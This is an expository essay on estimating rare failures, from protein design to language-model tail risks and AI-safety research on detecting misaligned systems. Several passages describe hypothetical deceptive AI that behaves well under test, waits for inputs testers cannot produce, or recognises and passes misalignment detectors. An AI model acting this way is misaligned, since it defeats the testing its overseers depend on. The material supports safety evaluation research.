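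To estimate probabilities, Sun and colleagues recommend using an AI model to choose which physics-based simulations to continue. The AI model would guide the search towards extremes, and the physics-based model would simulate the weather. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an AI emulator with a physics-based climate model for this purpose. As with the surrogate methods for failure probabilities, errors in the AI model can waste simulations without necessarily biasing the estimate, although the physics-based model can still be wrong.

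### Searching for better designs

Protein engineers face a similar problem in offline model-based optimisation, the search for better designs using only a fixed set of existing measurements. Their models usually contain no physical equations. A protein of 200 amino acids has 3,800 variants with one substitution and about 7.2 million with two, so even a large data set covers a tiny fraction of the possible variants.

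Suppose ten mutations each raise a protein's activity by 1 unit when made alone, but every pair interferes and costs 0.2 units. With k mutations, the true gain is

k − 0.1k(k − 1)

The training data contain no protein with more than two of the ten mutations, and the model adds up the mutations' separate effects. For two mutations it predicts a gain of 2, close to the true gain of 1.8. A search for the highest prediction selects all ten mutations, with a predicted gain of 10, but their true gain is 1. The highest true gain is 3, from a protein with five or six mutations.

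One remedy is to lower the model's predictions away from the data. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) does this during training. The algorithm repeatedly starts from known designs and uses gradient ascent to find designs that the current model scores highly. It then adjusts the model to reduce

average squared error + α × (average prediction for designs found by the search − average prediction for known designs)

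The squared error keeps the model accurate on the measured designs. The second term lowers predictions for the designs that the search reaches, and α sets how strongly it does so. This is meant to keep the model from overestimating unfamiliar designs near the training data.

A simpler penalty shows the trade-off. Suppose the protein engineer subtracts q(k − 2)² from the prediction for any protein with k mutations, where k is greater than two.

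| q | Mutations chosen | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

A moderate penalty recovers most of the possible gain, and its exact size matters little between 0.1 and 0.25. A large penalty makes the prediction more accurate but loses much of the improvement. The engineer cannot choose q from her data, because the data cover at most two mutations. If the mutations did not interfere at all, a q of 0.25 would still lead her to choose four and lose six of the ten available units.

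The other remedy restricts the search and leaves the predictions unchanged. In *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, Brookes and colleagues (2019) fit a generative model p(x) to known designs and look for designs that are plausible under that model and likely to meet a target. As in the earlier request for examples of weak brackets, each design gets a probability proportional to p(x) P(S | x), where S is the event that the design meets the target.

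Very few designs from p(x) meet an ambitious target, so the method approaches it in stages. It draws designs from a search model q(x), weights each one by P(S | x) × p(x)/q(x), and fits a new search model to the weighted designs. It then raises the target and repeats. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance sampling correction, and it stops the search from drifting freely towards high predictions.

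For example, suppose one design has a 90 per cent predicted chance of meeting the target and a probability of 10⁻¹² under the generative model, while another has a 1 per cent predicted chance and a probability of 10⁻⁶. The second design is about 11,000 times as probable in the final distribution. This weighting protects against a predictor that is badly wrong about implausible designs, but it also makes an excellent unfamiliar design very hard to find.

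An earlier method, described in *Design by adaptive sampling*, accepted the opposite risk. Brookes and Listgarten (2018) criticised methods that keep the search close to an initial data set, because this can restrict exploration unnecessarily. Their criticism is reasonable if the predictor is reliable throughout the design space, but if it is reliable only near the data, the restriction stops the search from exploiting the predictor's errors. Adaptive sampling also depends on a learned generative model, which can be wrong about rare designs, where data are scarce.

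The two fields also differ in what researchers can check. New weather records occur every year whether or not a model predicted them, so researchers can count both the extremes it missed and its false alarms. Protein engineers usually make only the designs the model ranks highly, which exposes its overestimates but not the good designs it ranked too low. However, they can make and measure the top-ranked protein, whereas nobody can create the simulated heatwave to check whether it would have been 3.7 °C hotter.

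## Estimating the rare outputs of language models

When the question is how often a language model gives a certain answer, the model itself is the thing under study, and anyone who has it can run it on any input and see what it does. A weather model stands in for the real atmosphere, and nobody can produce a real heatwave on demand to check it. Language models are therefore a favourable case for the view that rare-event estimates can be corrected. The remaining difficulty is that the event is too rare to see in any practical number of runs.

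Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low-probability estimation. Given a model M, a stated distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no test C on the model's output, the task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1)

when this probability is too small for random sampling. If 65,536 random inputs produce no hits, they can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

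### The experiment

Wu and Hilton used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each of 48,262 possible next tokens a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output, so every input had exactly one output. The rare event was the model outputting a particular target token.

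They defined eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, English words and Spanish words. In each one, they drew every token independently. The resulting strings are mostly gibberish, but their exact probabilities, which importance sampling requires, are easy to compute.

To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens whose measured probabilities lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. On average, even the most common targets would appear less than once in that many runs on random inputs.

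### Searching for inputs that produce the target

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, and they differ in how they build a proposal distribution that favours the target.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling adjusts each position in the string separately. The gradient of the target's logit shows roughly how much each possible token would raise that logit. If sᵢ(x) is the average effect of token x at position i, the new probability of that token is

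qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

where pᵢ(x) is its original probability and a smaller T favours helpful tokens more strongly. The method draws a batch of inputs, updates the average effects, and repeats. Its weakness is that it treats positions as independent. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, no single token looks especially helpful.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling scores the whole string, using

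q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(Mₜ(x)/T)

where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit on input x. Sampling from this distribution directly would require a sum over all possible strings, so the method takes a random walk. At each step it proposes replacing one token, with a preference for replacements that the gradient favours. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit strings in proportion to q(x). Wu and Hilton discarded the first third of each walk and allowed this method extra runs to make up for it.

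### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods run the network on ordinary inputs, record its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), and extrapolate from them. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation. It doesn't require finding an input that produces the target.

The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input. It fits a normal curve to these gaps and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the gap reaches zero.

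Quadratic Logit Decomposition starts from the 512 activations that determine the logits. It rescales them so that different directions are uncorrelated, then splits each set of activations into a part a, along one chosen direction, and a remainder b. It treats a and b as independent, so it can pair the a from any input with the b from any other. This turns 65,536 inputs into 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target. A sorting step avoids the need to check each combination individually.

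The number of inputs the method needs depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the target. If they contribute equally, it needs about 1/√p inputs for an event with probability p, or about 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If one part matters twice as much as the other, that same event takes about 100,000 inputs. If only one part matters, it takes about a billion, the same as random sampling.

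### How the methods scored

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is zero for a correct estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Because several methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with the formula ax^c + b, fitting the constants to the true probabilities of other targets.

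| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14-fold |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12-fold |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9-fold |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7-fold |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5-fold |

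The last column converts their results for a second score, the squared error of the logarithm, into a root-mean-square factor.

Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods at every model size. The random walk did best on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved when run on many more inputs, but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling. Its remaining error therefore comes from treating a and b as independent.

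Correction helps here, but a fivefold error is still large, and the adjustment makes the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because fitting a, b and c requires true probabilities for similar events, which someone estimating an unknown risk wouldn't have. Results also vary a lot around the averages. On the four-layer model, the random walk's loss was 0.55 for inputs that follow a simple repeated pattern but 2.08 for hexadecimal strings, not far below the 2.48 from giving every target the same estimate.

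### Why look for methods that need no failing input?

Importance sampling returns zero if its search finds no input that produces the event. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash function turns any input into a string that looks random, and finding an input with a chosen hash is computationally infeasible. But the probability of that hash is easy to estimate. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so treating the output as random gives a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

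*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from Wu and Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, applies the same reasoning to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. It considers a system with harmful aims that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a system might occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, but too rarely for testers to find an input that exposes it. It would still be more likely to behave harmfully than a harmless system. A rough estimate of that probability could distinguish the two, because a harmless system is very unlikely to take a complicated catastrophic action by accident.

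The Center proposes to follow a whole distribution of inputs through the network. One version works like this:

1. Join the AI system and the detector that labels its outputs into a single network.
2. Describe the inputs by a normal distribution over many variables.
3. For each layer, find the normal distribution whose mean and covariances match those of the layer's output.
4. At the end, read off the probability that the detector reports a catastrophe.

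A more ambitious version would look for features, or patterns of activation with a recognisable role. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when 20 features are active together, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small for any search to confirm. The Center acknowledges that methods of this kind haven't yet beaten importance sampling in its experiments.

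### When features share a cause

Multiplying the features' probabilities can badly underestimate the risk if the features have a common cause. Suppose each of the 20 features is active on one input in 100, and they are independent except that one input in a million activates them all. The estimate is 10⁻⁴⁰, but the true probability is about one in a million, which is 10³⁴ times higher. The error grows exponentially with the number of features, because each extra feature that shares the cause makes the estimate 100 times smaller and leaves the true probability unchanged.

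The problem would be hard to detect in ordinary data, because the correlation between any two of these features would be about 0.0001, and reliably distinguishing this from zero would take hundreds of millions of inputs.

A system's deliberate choice to take a harmful action is a natural example of a common cause, so the independence assumption is weakest in the case that most worries the Center. The estimate could still be right if the method identified the choice itself as a feature. But methods for finding features are usually designed to describe typical activations accurately, and the Center notes that a feature for lethality might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary inputs. Such a method could easily leave that feature out.

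Wrongly assuming independence can also make an estimate too high. Let a and b be the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius 1. They are uncorrelated, but a + b cannot exceed about 1.41, because one coordinate must be small when the other is near 1. A method that assumes independence would pair the a from one point with the b from another, and would estimate a probability of about 8.5 per cent that a + b exceeds 1.5, when the true probability is zero.

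Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested Quadratic Logit Decomposition on Wu and Hilton's models and distributions and found that its main problem was overestimation. Its estimates were generally too high, especially for the rarest targets. This doesn't refute the objection about common causes, because the targets were single output tokens, not conjunctions of 20 features.

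### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If each stage keeps one case in ten, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. Their method applies this idea, called multilevel splitting, to activations:

1. Draw a set of artificial activations from a distribution fitted to real ones.
2. Score each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
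3. Set a threshold, discard the activations below it and record the share that remain.
4. Replace the discarded activations with copies of the survivors, and move the copies around at random without letting any fall below the threshold.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the score reaches zero, where the target wins, and multiply the recorded shares.

The method does not require an input that makes the model fail, but its estimate depends on the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu chose one with heavier tails than the normal distribution, but it still treats the rescaled activations as independent of one another. Some of the artificial activations may also not correspond to any possible text.

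They also replaced the scoring rule. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss for one target is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so the estimates don't need to be adjusted first. The exponent α determines whether the loss penalizes underestimates or overestimates more. Underestimates and overestimates by the same factor give about the same loss when α is 1.5, and underestimates give a larger loss when α is higher. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.

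With α at 1.5, multilevel splitting beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) and both importance-sampling methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α at 2, QLD did better than splitting because QLD's errors were mostly overestimates. An engineer who worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm might therefore prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate.

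Importance sampling lost its lead partly because it often estimated the probability of the rarest targets as zero, and Parulekar and Liu scored those zeros without adjusting them. Their comparison is closer to real use, where nobody has the true probabilities needed for an adjustment.

The estimates in both papers can be checked against brute force down to about one in a billion, but the check is weak at that level. A target with that probability appears only about four times in 2³² runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48 per cent. Choosing targets by their measured probability also creates a selection effect. A target had to appear at least five times to be included. One with a true probability of 5 in 10 billion has about a 7 per cent chance of doing so, and its measured probability would then be at least 2.3 times the true one. When Parulekar and Liu removed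 the targets with the least certain measurements, they found that their method's advantage was concentrated among the rarest targets, where the brute-force figures are also least reliable.

### Rare answers to one request

Chatbots normally answer with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, without any wording designed to get around the models' safeguards.

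| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single attempt used each model's most likely token at every step, and the repeated attempts used random sampling. A test with one answer per request would miss most of the requests that eventually produce harm.

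Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid sampling 10,000 answers per request. They sampled from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weighted the answers to correct for the difference. With 1,000 answers per request, most estimates were close to the brute-force figures from 10,000. They report that about 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

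The brute-force check can't go much lower than that, because when the probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers contains only one harmful answer on average. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which brute force found no harmful answers, which distorts the comparison for low probabilities. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of being included, and if it is, its brute-force figure is at least ten times too high. Their published examples nevertheless include an estimate of 5 in a trillion. That estimate may be right, or the modified model may have failed to produce the kinds of harmful answer that the original model would give.

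Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. For the request estimated at 5 in a trillion, the worst rewording had an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000. Picking the highest of 25 estimates can overstate the probability because of the optimizer's curse, but ordinary sampling of responses to the highest-scoring rewordings gave results in line with the estimates. The probability for one exact wording is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when thousands of people ask for similar things.

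### Forecasting from the worst requests seen so far

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to move from individual requests to a whole population. Let F(r) be the share of requests whose probability of a harmful answer is at most r. The probability that at least one of n independent requests exceeds r is

1 − F(r)ⁿ

If one request in 10,000 exceeds r, for example, a set of 10,000 requests has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one that does. F(r) is hard to estimate when a test set is too small to contain any requests above r.

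*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small test to the much larger number that a model will receive in use. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, 100 have a probability of harm above 1 in 10,000, ten are above 1 in 1,000, and one is above 1 in 100. If this pattern continues, a million requests will include about 100 with a probability above 1 in 10. The test contained no such requests, so the forecast depends entirely on the pattern continuing. The pattern can't hold at every level of risk, because it also implies that ten requests in a million have a probability above 1.

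Angell and colleagues explain that Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by using the probability that the model produces one specific harmful text. The model's token probabilities give this probability exactly, however small it is, so it needs no brute-force check. But the model could express the same harmful content in many other ways, so this probability can be far below the total probability of a harmful output.

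Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead. They divided 7,725 reworded requests at random, made forecasts from 30 per cent of them, and found that the forecasts closely matched the results for the other 70 per cent. This test was fairly easy because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and, if they divided the rewordings individually, nearly every request in the second group had other versions in the first. The results used for comparison were also importance-sampling estimates, so the test provides no new check against brute force.

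### Estimates without access to the model's internals

Companies often provide models only as online services, without revealing activations or token probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply a form of multilevel splitting that needs only prompts and answers. They tested ten open models for two wasteful behaviours: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. They also tested answer length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

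Each prompt starts as 200 normally distributed random numbers, which a fixed procedure converts into 40 tokens from another language model's vocabulary. Small changes to the numbers usually produce similar prompts, so the method can move gradually towards prompts that produce longer answers. At each stage, it keeps the tenth of the prompts that produced the longest answers.

An estimated 3.4 prompts in 10,000 lead Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, to produce at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate used 3,700 prompts, and random sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3 in 100. The open model Phi-4-reasoning reached the limit on all 200 of its initial prompts, so the behaviour wasn't rare for that model.

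Eshra and colleagues ran their method five times in each of four cases and compared the results with brute force. In every case, the average estimate fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval for the brute-force figure. They claim accuracy only over the range of probabilities in those comparisons and describe much smaller estimates as unvalidated. The lowest estimate in their main results is 2.3 in 10,000.

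The results also depend heavily on how the prompts are made. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of an overlong answer was 55 per cent with prompts based on its own vocabulary and 0.9 per cent with prompts based on another model's. Both figures could be correct, because they apply to different distributions of prompts. Neither describes ordinary use, and Eshra and colleagues say their estimates shouldn't be read that way.

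### The detector is often a learned model too

A computer can count tokens or check whether a particular token ranked highest without error. Deciding whether an answer is harmful is harder, and researchers usually leave it to another learned model. Angell and colleagues used a language model trained to score harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted any answer that scored at least 0.75 as harmful. Wu and Hilton suggest a similar approach for buggy code, where the event is GPT-4 reporting a bug.

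This brings back the problem that seemed to be absent when the language model itself was under study. The estimate is now the probability that the detector labels an answer harmful. If h is the true probability of harm, m is the share of harmful answers the detector misses and f is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, then

measured probability = (1 − m)h + f(1 − h)

Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and the detector catches every harmful answer but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The measured probability of a harmful answer is then 101 in a million, and 99 per cent of the flagged answers are harmless. The detector would still look excellent in an ordinary test. Brute force wouldn't reveal the error, because it relies on the same detector.

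False alarms can also inflate the count of requests that eventually produce a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per request, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag 63 per cent of requests at least once. False alarms seem to have been rarer than that in this experiment, because only 17.9 per cent of Olmo-3-7B's requests had a flagged answer. This implies a rate of at most about 2 in 100,000 if false alarms were equally likely for every request. That rate could explain only a small part of the 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the detector raises more false alarms on Llama's answers.

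Importance sampling has the practical advantage of producing answers that a person can read, whereas activation extrapolation gives only a number. A reviewer can remove false alarms from the flagged answers and recompute the estimate. Reading some of the modified model's unflagged answers would also reveal harm that the detector missed.

Human checking works only for harm that a person can recognise. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable system could cause harm that evades detection. The Alignment Research Center wants a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe and that a useful AI system would almost never trigger. It acknowledges that its researchers do not yet know how to build one.

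## Adversarial queries and estimates used as training targets

A rare-event probability describes how often a model fails on inputs from a stated distribution. Even when correct, it can be a poor guide to the risk from someone who picks inputs because the model fails on them.

Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to one random request in a billion. A tester who tries a million random requests has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one of these requests. An attacker whose search raises the rate to one in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one within 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The tester would need a billion random requests for the same chance. The tester and the attacker query the same model but draw their requests from different distributions.

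A few attackers can account for most of a model's dangerous answers. Suppose a model answers dangerously about once per billion ordinary requests and once per 1,000 requests from attackers. If it receives a billion requests and one in 10,000 comes from an attacker, ordinary users will get about one dangerous answer and attackers will get about 100.

The engineer in the earlier examples wanted strong brackets and selected the model's errors by accident. An attacker looks for those errors on purpose, which is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart.

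### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a learned model get it wrong. The standard cases involve image classifiers. If L(f(x), y) is the model's loss on image x with correct label y, ordinary testing measures the average of L over many images. The attacker instead looks for

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

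where ε is small enough that a person would still give the image the same label.

Random changes are a poor way to find these failures. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a small change to any one of them moves the classifier's score by one unit, up or down. Random changes to all the numbers mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about √3,072, or 55 units. If every change is chosen to move the score in the same direction, it moves by 3,072 units. A classifier can therefore be right after nearly every small change to an image and still fail on a few.

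The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers search for such inputs and add them to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 image classifiers trained this way with ordinary ones. One test uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and lets the attack change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The 98 defended models, published between 2018 and 2024, classified 53 per cent of the attacked images correctly on average, and the most robust one classified 75.3 per cent correctly.

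That model also classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary model, so it made about 13 times as many mistakes on these images. Part of the difference comes from network design. On average, the defended CIFAR-10 models were 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

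The 75.3 per cent figure comes from a standard set of four attacks, so a better search might find more failures. It also covers only small changes to colour values, and Wu and Hilton note that protection against one search method generally transfers weakly to others. About a quarter of the images have at least one altered version that the model gets wrong, but such versions could be extremely rare among all the possible small changes, so the figure does not give a probability of failure.

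### The searcher as a distribution

Developers of language models often use a red team, a group that tries to make the system misbehave, and then train the system until the inputs the team found no longer work. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may later try kinds of input the team never considered, or search with more resources than the team had.

It proposes treating the red team as a random process that draws inputs from a distribution D. The red team's chance of success on each attempt is then a rare-event probability, except that D describes a deliberate search. A red team that finds nothing may still have had a small chance of success on each attempt. If that chance is one in a million, a red team that makes 10,000 attempts will find nothing 99 per cent of the time, so its result will usually be the same as for a safe system. An accurate estimate of the chance would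 let the developer predict about ten successes if attackers made ten million attempts by the same process.

Hilton's *Low probability estimation* describes a system that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it forged newspaper articles from that year, but the system might notice an implausible detail, such as the name of the president. Hilton suggests choosing such details at random, so that some combinations will look convincing even though nobody knows which. With three details and 1,000 options for each, perhaps one combination in a billion would work, so sampling would almost certainly miss it. A method that examines the inside of the model might find the three checks and determine what the model does when all three pass.

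Hilton suggests that an estimation method might accept a description of D, such as "all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros", even though finding one of those inputs could be infeasible. The testers may therefore not need to be able to produce inputs from D.

### What distribution shift does to the estimate

An estimate for the red team's distribution still applies only to that distribution. Let R be the distribution of inputs in real use. If no input is more than r times as likely under R as under D, then

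P(failure under R) ≤ r × P(failure under D)

The harm from quantilization is limited for the same reason. If the estimate for D is one in a trillion and r is 1,000, the real risk is at most one in a billion. But the developer has to know r, which depends on inputs that attackers may not have invented yet.

One remedy is to broaden D. The Center suggests adding noise to the training inputs or using other AI systems to modify them. The uniform distribution over all inputs would include every input that causes a catastrophe, but nearly all of its probability would fall on gibberish. A realistic request could then be so much more likely in practice than under D that the bound would be useless.

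A system with harmful aims could also wait for an input that the testers can't produce. In one of the Center's examples, the system picks a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve eventually. If the solution is a particular 256-bit number, a tester who tries random numbers has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance per try of finding it. Once someone publishes the solution, the system may be almost certain to see it. The 1 in 10⁷⁷ estimate would be right for the testers' distribution, but testers who relied on it would miss the danger.

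The Center accepts that broader distributions won't catch every case like this. It hopes to build estimates that use whatever information the system itself has about its future inputs, but extracting that information is a separate unsolved problem. When an audience member asked why a probability for an ordinary distribution should be informative about an adversarial one, Hilton replied that all adversarial training has this difficulty, because testers have to think of plausible situations. He added that he wasn't sure this was a very good answer.

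### Training a system to lower its estimated risk

A developer can also try to train a model to lower its estimated risk. Wu and Hilton suggest using gradient descent, provided that the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters. With importance sampling, only inputs that cause a failure contribute to the estimate. Lowering it therefore means finding such inputs and changing the model's behaviour on them, which is essentially adversarial training.

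For this reason, Wu and Hilton describe minimising an estimated probability as a generalisation of adversarial training. Methods that extrapolate from activations don't need a failing input, so they could offer new ways to make rare failures rarer. The Center outlines one version, in which an adversary looks for the distribution with the highest estimated risk and training then lowers that estimate:

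min over systems M of max over distributions D of P̂(M, D)

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which each D consists of a single input. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes training a system with the general method until its estimated risk of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small.

When training is used to lower a model's estimated risk, the estimate becomes a proxy for the true risk. A model can have a low estimate because it is safe or because the method underestimates its risk, and selecting for low estimates favours both. Suppose a developer has 1,000 finished models whose true risks are typically one in a million, with a spread of one power of ten. The estimates are typically wrong by a factor of five, which is about as accurate as the best method in Wu and Hilton's largest model. If the logarithms of the true risks and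 of the errors are normally distributed, the model with the lowest estimate will have an estimated risk of about 1 in 9 billion and a true risk of about 1 in 450 million. That model is much safer than a typical one, but its estimate is about 20 times too low.

Gradient descent can do more damage than choosing among finished models, because it can change how the estimate relates to the risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires two internal features to be active together. Each is active on 1 input in 100, and they are independent, so an estimate that multiplies their probabilities correctly gives 1 in 10,000. Then suppose training makes each feature active on only 1 input in 1,000, but always on the same inputs. The estimate falls to 1 in 1,000,000, while the true risk rises to 1 in 1,000. Lowering the estimate neither encourages nor prevents this overlap, so it would happen only if something else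 in training favoured it.

Importance sampling fails in a different way when its search misses a region that contains failures. If half the failures lie in that region, training can remove every failure the search finds and bring the estimate down to zero. The true risk will have fallen only by half, assuming that training leaves the missed region unchanged.

The Center discusses a related problem with estimates that treat a model as a random example of its kind. Suppose a system acts catastrophically when 20 conditions all hold, and each condition holds when at least one of its three yes-or-no facts has the required value. A random input satisfies each condition with probability 7/8, so assuming the conditions are independent gives a probability of catastrophe of (7/8)²⁰, or about 7 per cent. That estimate is correct on average for randomly chosen conditions. But if every condition includes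 the same fact with the same required value, and the conditions share no other facts, the true probability is just over 50 per cent, because that one fact satisfies all 20 conditions half the time.

Training doesn't choose a model at random, so an average over random models can be badly wrong for the trained model. The Center hopes to start from such an average and update it with the same information that training used to shape the model. It also wants the estimator to be adversarially robust, meaning that it remains reliable when someone optimises against it. A method that is accurate on ordinary models, as in the experiments so far, may not be robust in this way.

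### Checking compared with training

A developer can avoid some of this pressure by leaving the estimate out of training and using it only to accept or reject finished models. The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) defends this approach for tests that detect misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with aims their developers didn't intend. In its example, 10 per cent of the available training ideas produce an aligned system, and the test passes 90 per cent of aligned systems and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones.

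If the developer picks ideas at random and accepts the first system that passes, Bayes' rule gives

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Out of 1,000 systems, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass the check, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A system that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, up from 10 per cent before the check. The developer should expect to train between five and six systems to get one that passes.

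The developer might instead penalise failing the test during training. The post assumes that any misaligned system that fails the test would pass after a small change to its parameters. Training may then make that change and leave the system misaligned. If all 1,000 systems end up passing, still only 100 of them are aligned, so a pass is no evidence of alignment.

The post compares this to two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker and test candidates by having them translate one sentence. Alice tests strangers in the street, and the first who can translate it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, so anyone can look up the translation before coming to him.

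Checking applies limited pressure because the test accepts 18 per cent of systems, or 1.7 nats of selection, and the developer never uses the result to adjust a system's parameters. Gradient descent uses the test to choose the direction of each adjustment, so it can find a way around the test that random choice would rarely find. Of the 50 and 10 per cent figures, only the first follows from the assumptions. According to the post, nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect the course of training.

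The advantage also depends on how good the test is and how common aligned systems are. If only 1 per cent of systems are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a system that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. Passing seven tests of that quality would raise the chance to about 56 per cent if their errors were independent, but tests that look for similar signs would probably make similar mistakes.

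A commenter on the post objects that training against a detector could also make more systems aligned. In the example, if training against the test made more than half of all systems aligned, a developer who did this would do better than one who used the test only for checking, even if every misaligned system then passed. The developer would also save the cost of the rejected systems. Which approach is better therefore depends on how much training improves the systems as well as how much it weakens the test.

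### When retries add up to selection

If the ideas are independent and the developer accepts the first system that passes, that system has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, whether it passes on the first attempt or the fiftieth. According to another comment, real ideas are likely to succeed or fail together, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard in general.

Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities: either 20 per cent of ideas work, or none do. The average is still 10 per cent, and if the first system passes, it still has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. But repeated failures are evidence that no idea works. A system that passes after ten failures has a 19 per cent chance of being aligned, and one that passes after 20 failures has a 3 per cent chance. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a system passes ends up with an aligned system only 35 per cent of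 the time.

Retries also become a form of optimisation if the developer uses the results to decide what to try next. The post acknowledges that developers normally do this with validation data, the examples they hold back to compare models. They learn from earlier scores and look for the highest one, so they can overfit to the validation data, though the post says this is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to the training data.

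Suppose the developer has 100 ideas. Ten produce aligned systems, which pass 90 per cent of the time. One produces misaligned systems that always pass, perhaps because they recognise the test. The other 89 produce misaligned systems that pass about 9 per cent of the time. Someone who picks ideas at random and accepts the first system that passes still has a 50 per cent chance of getting an aligned one.

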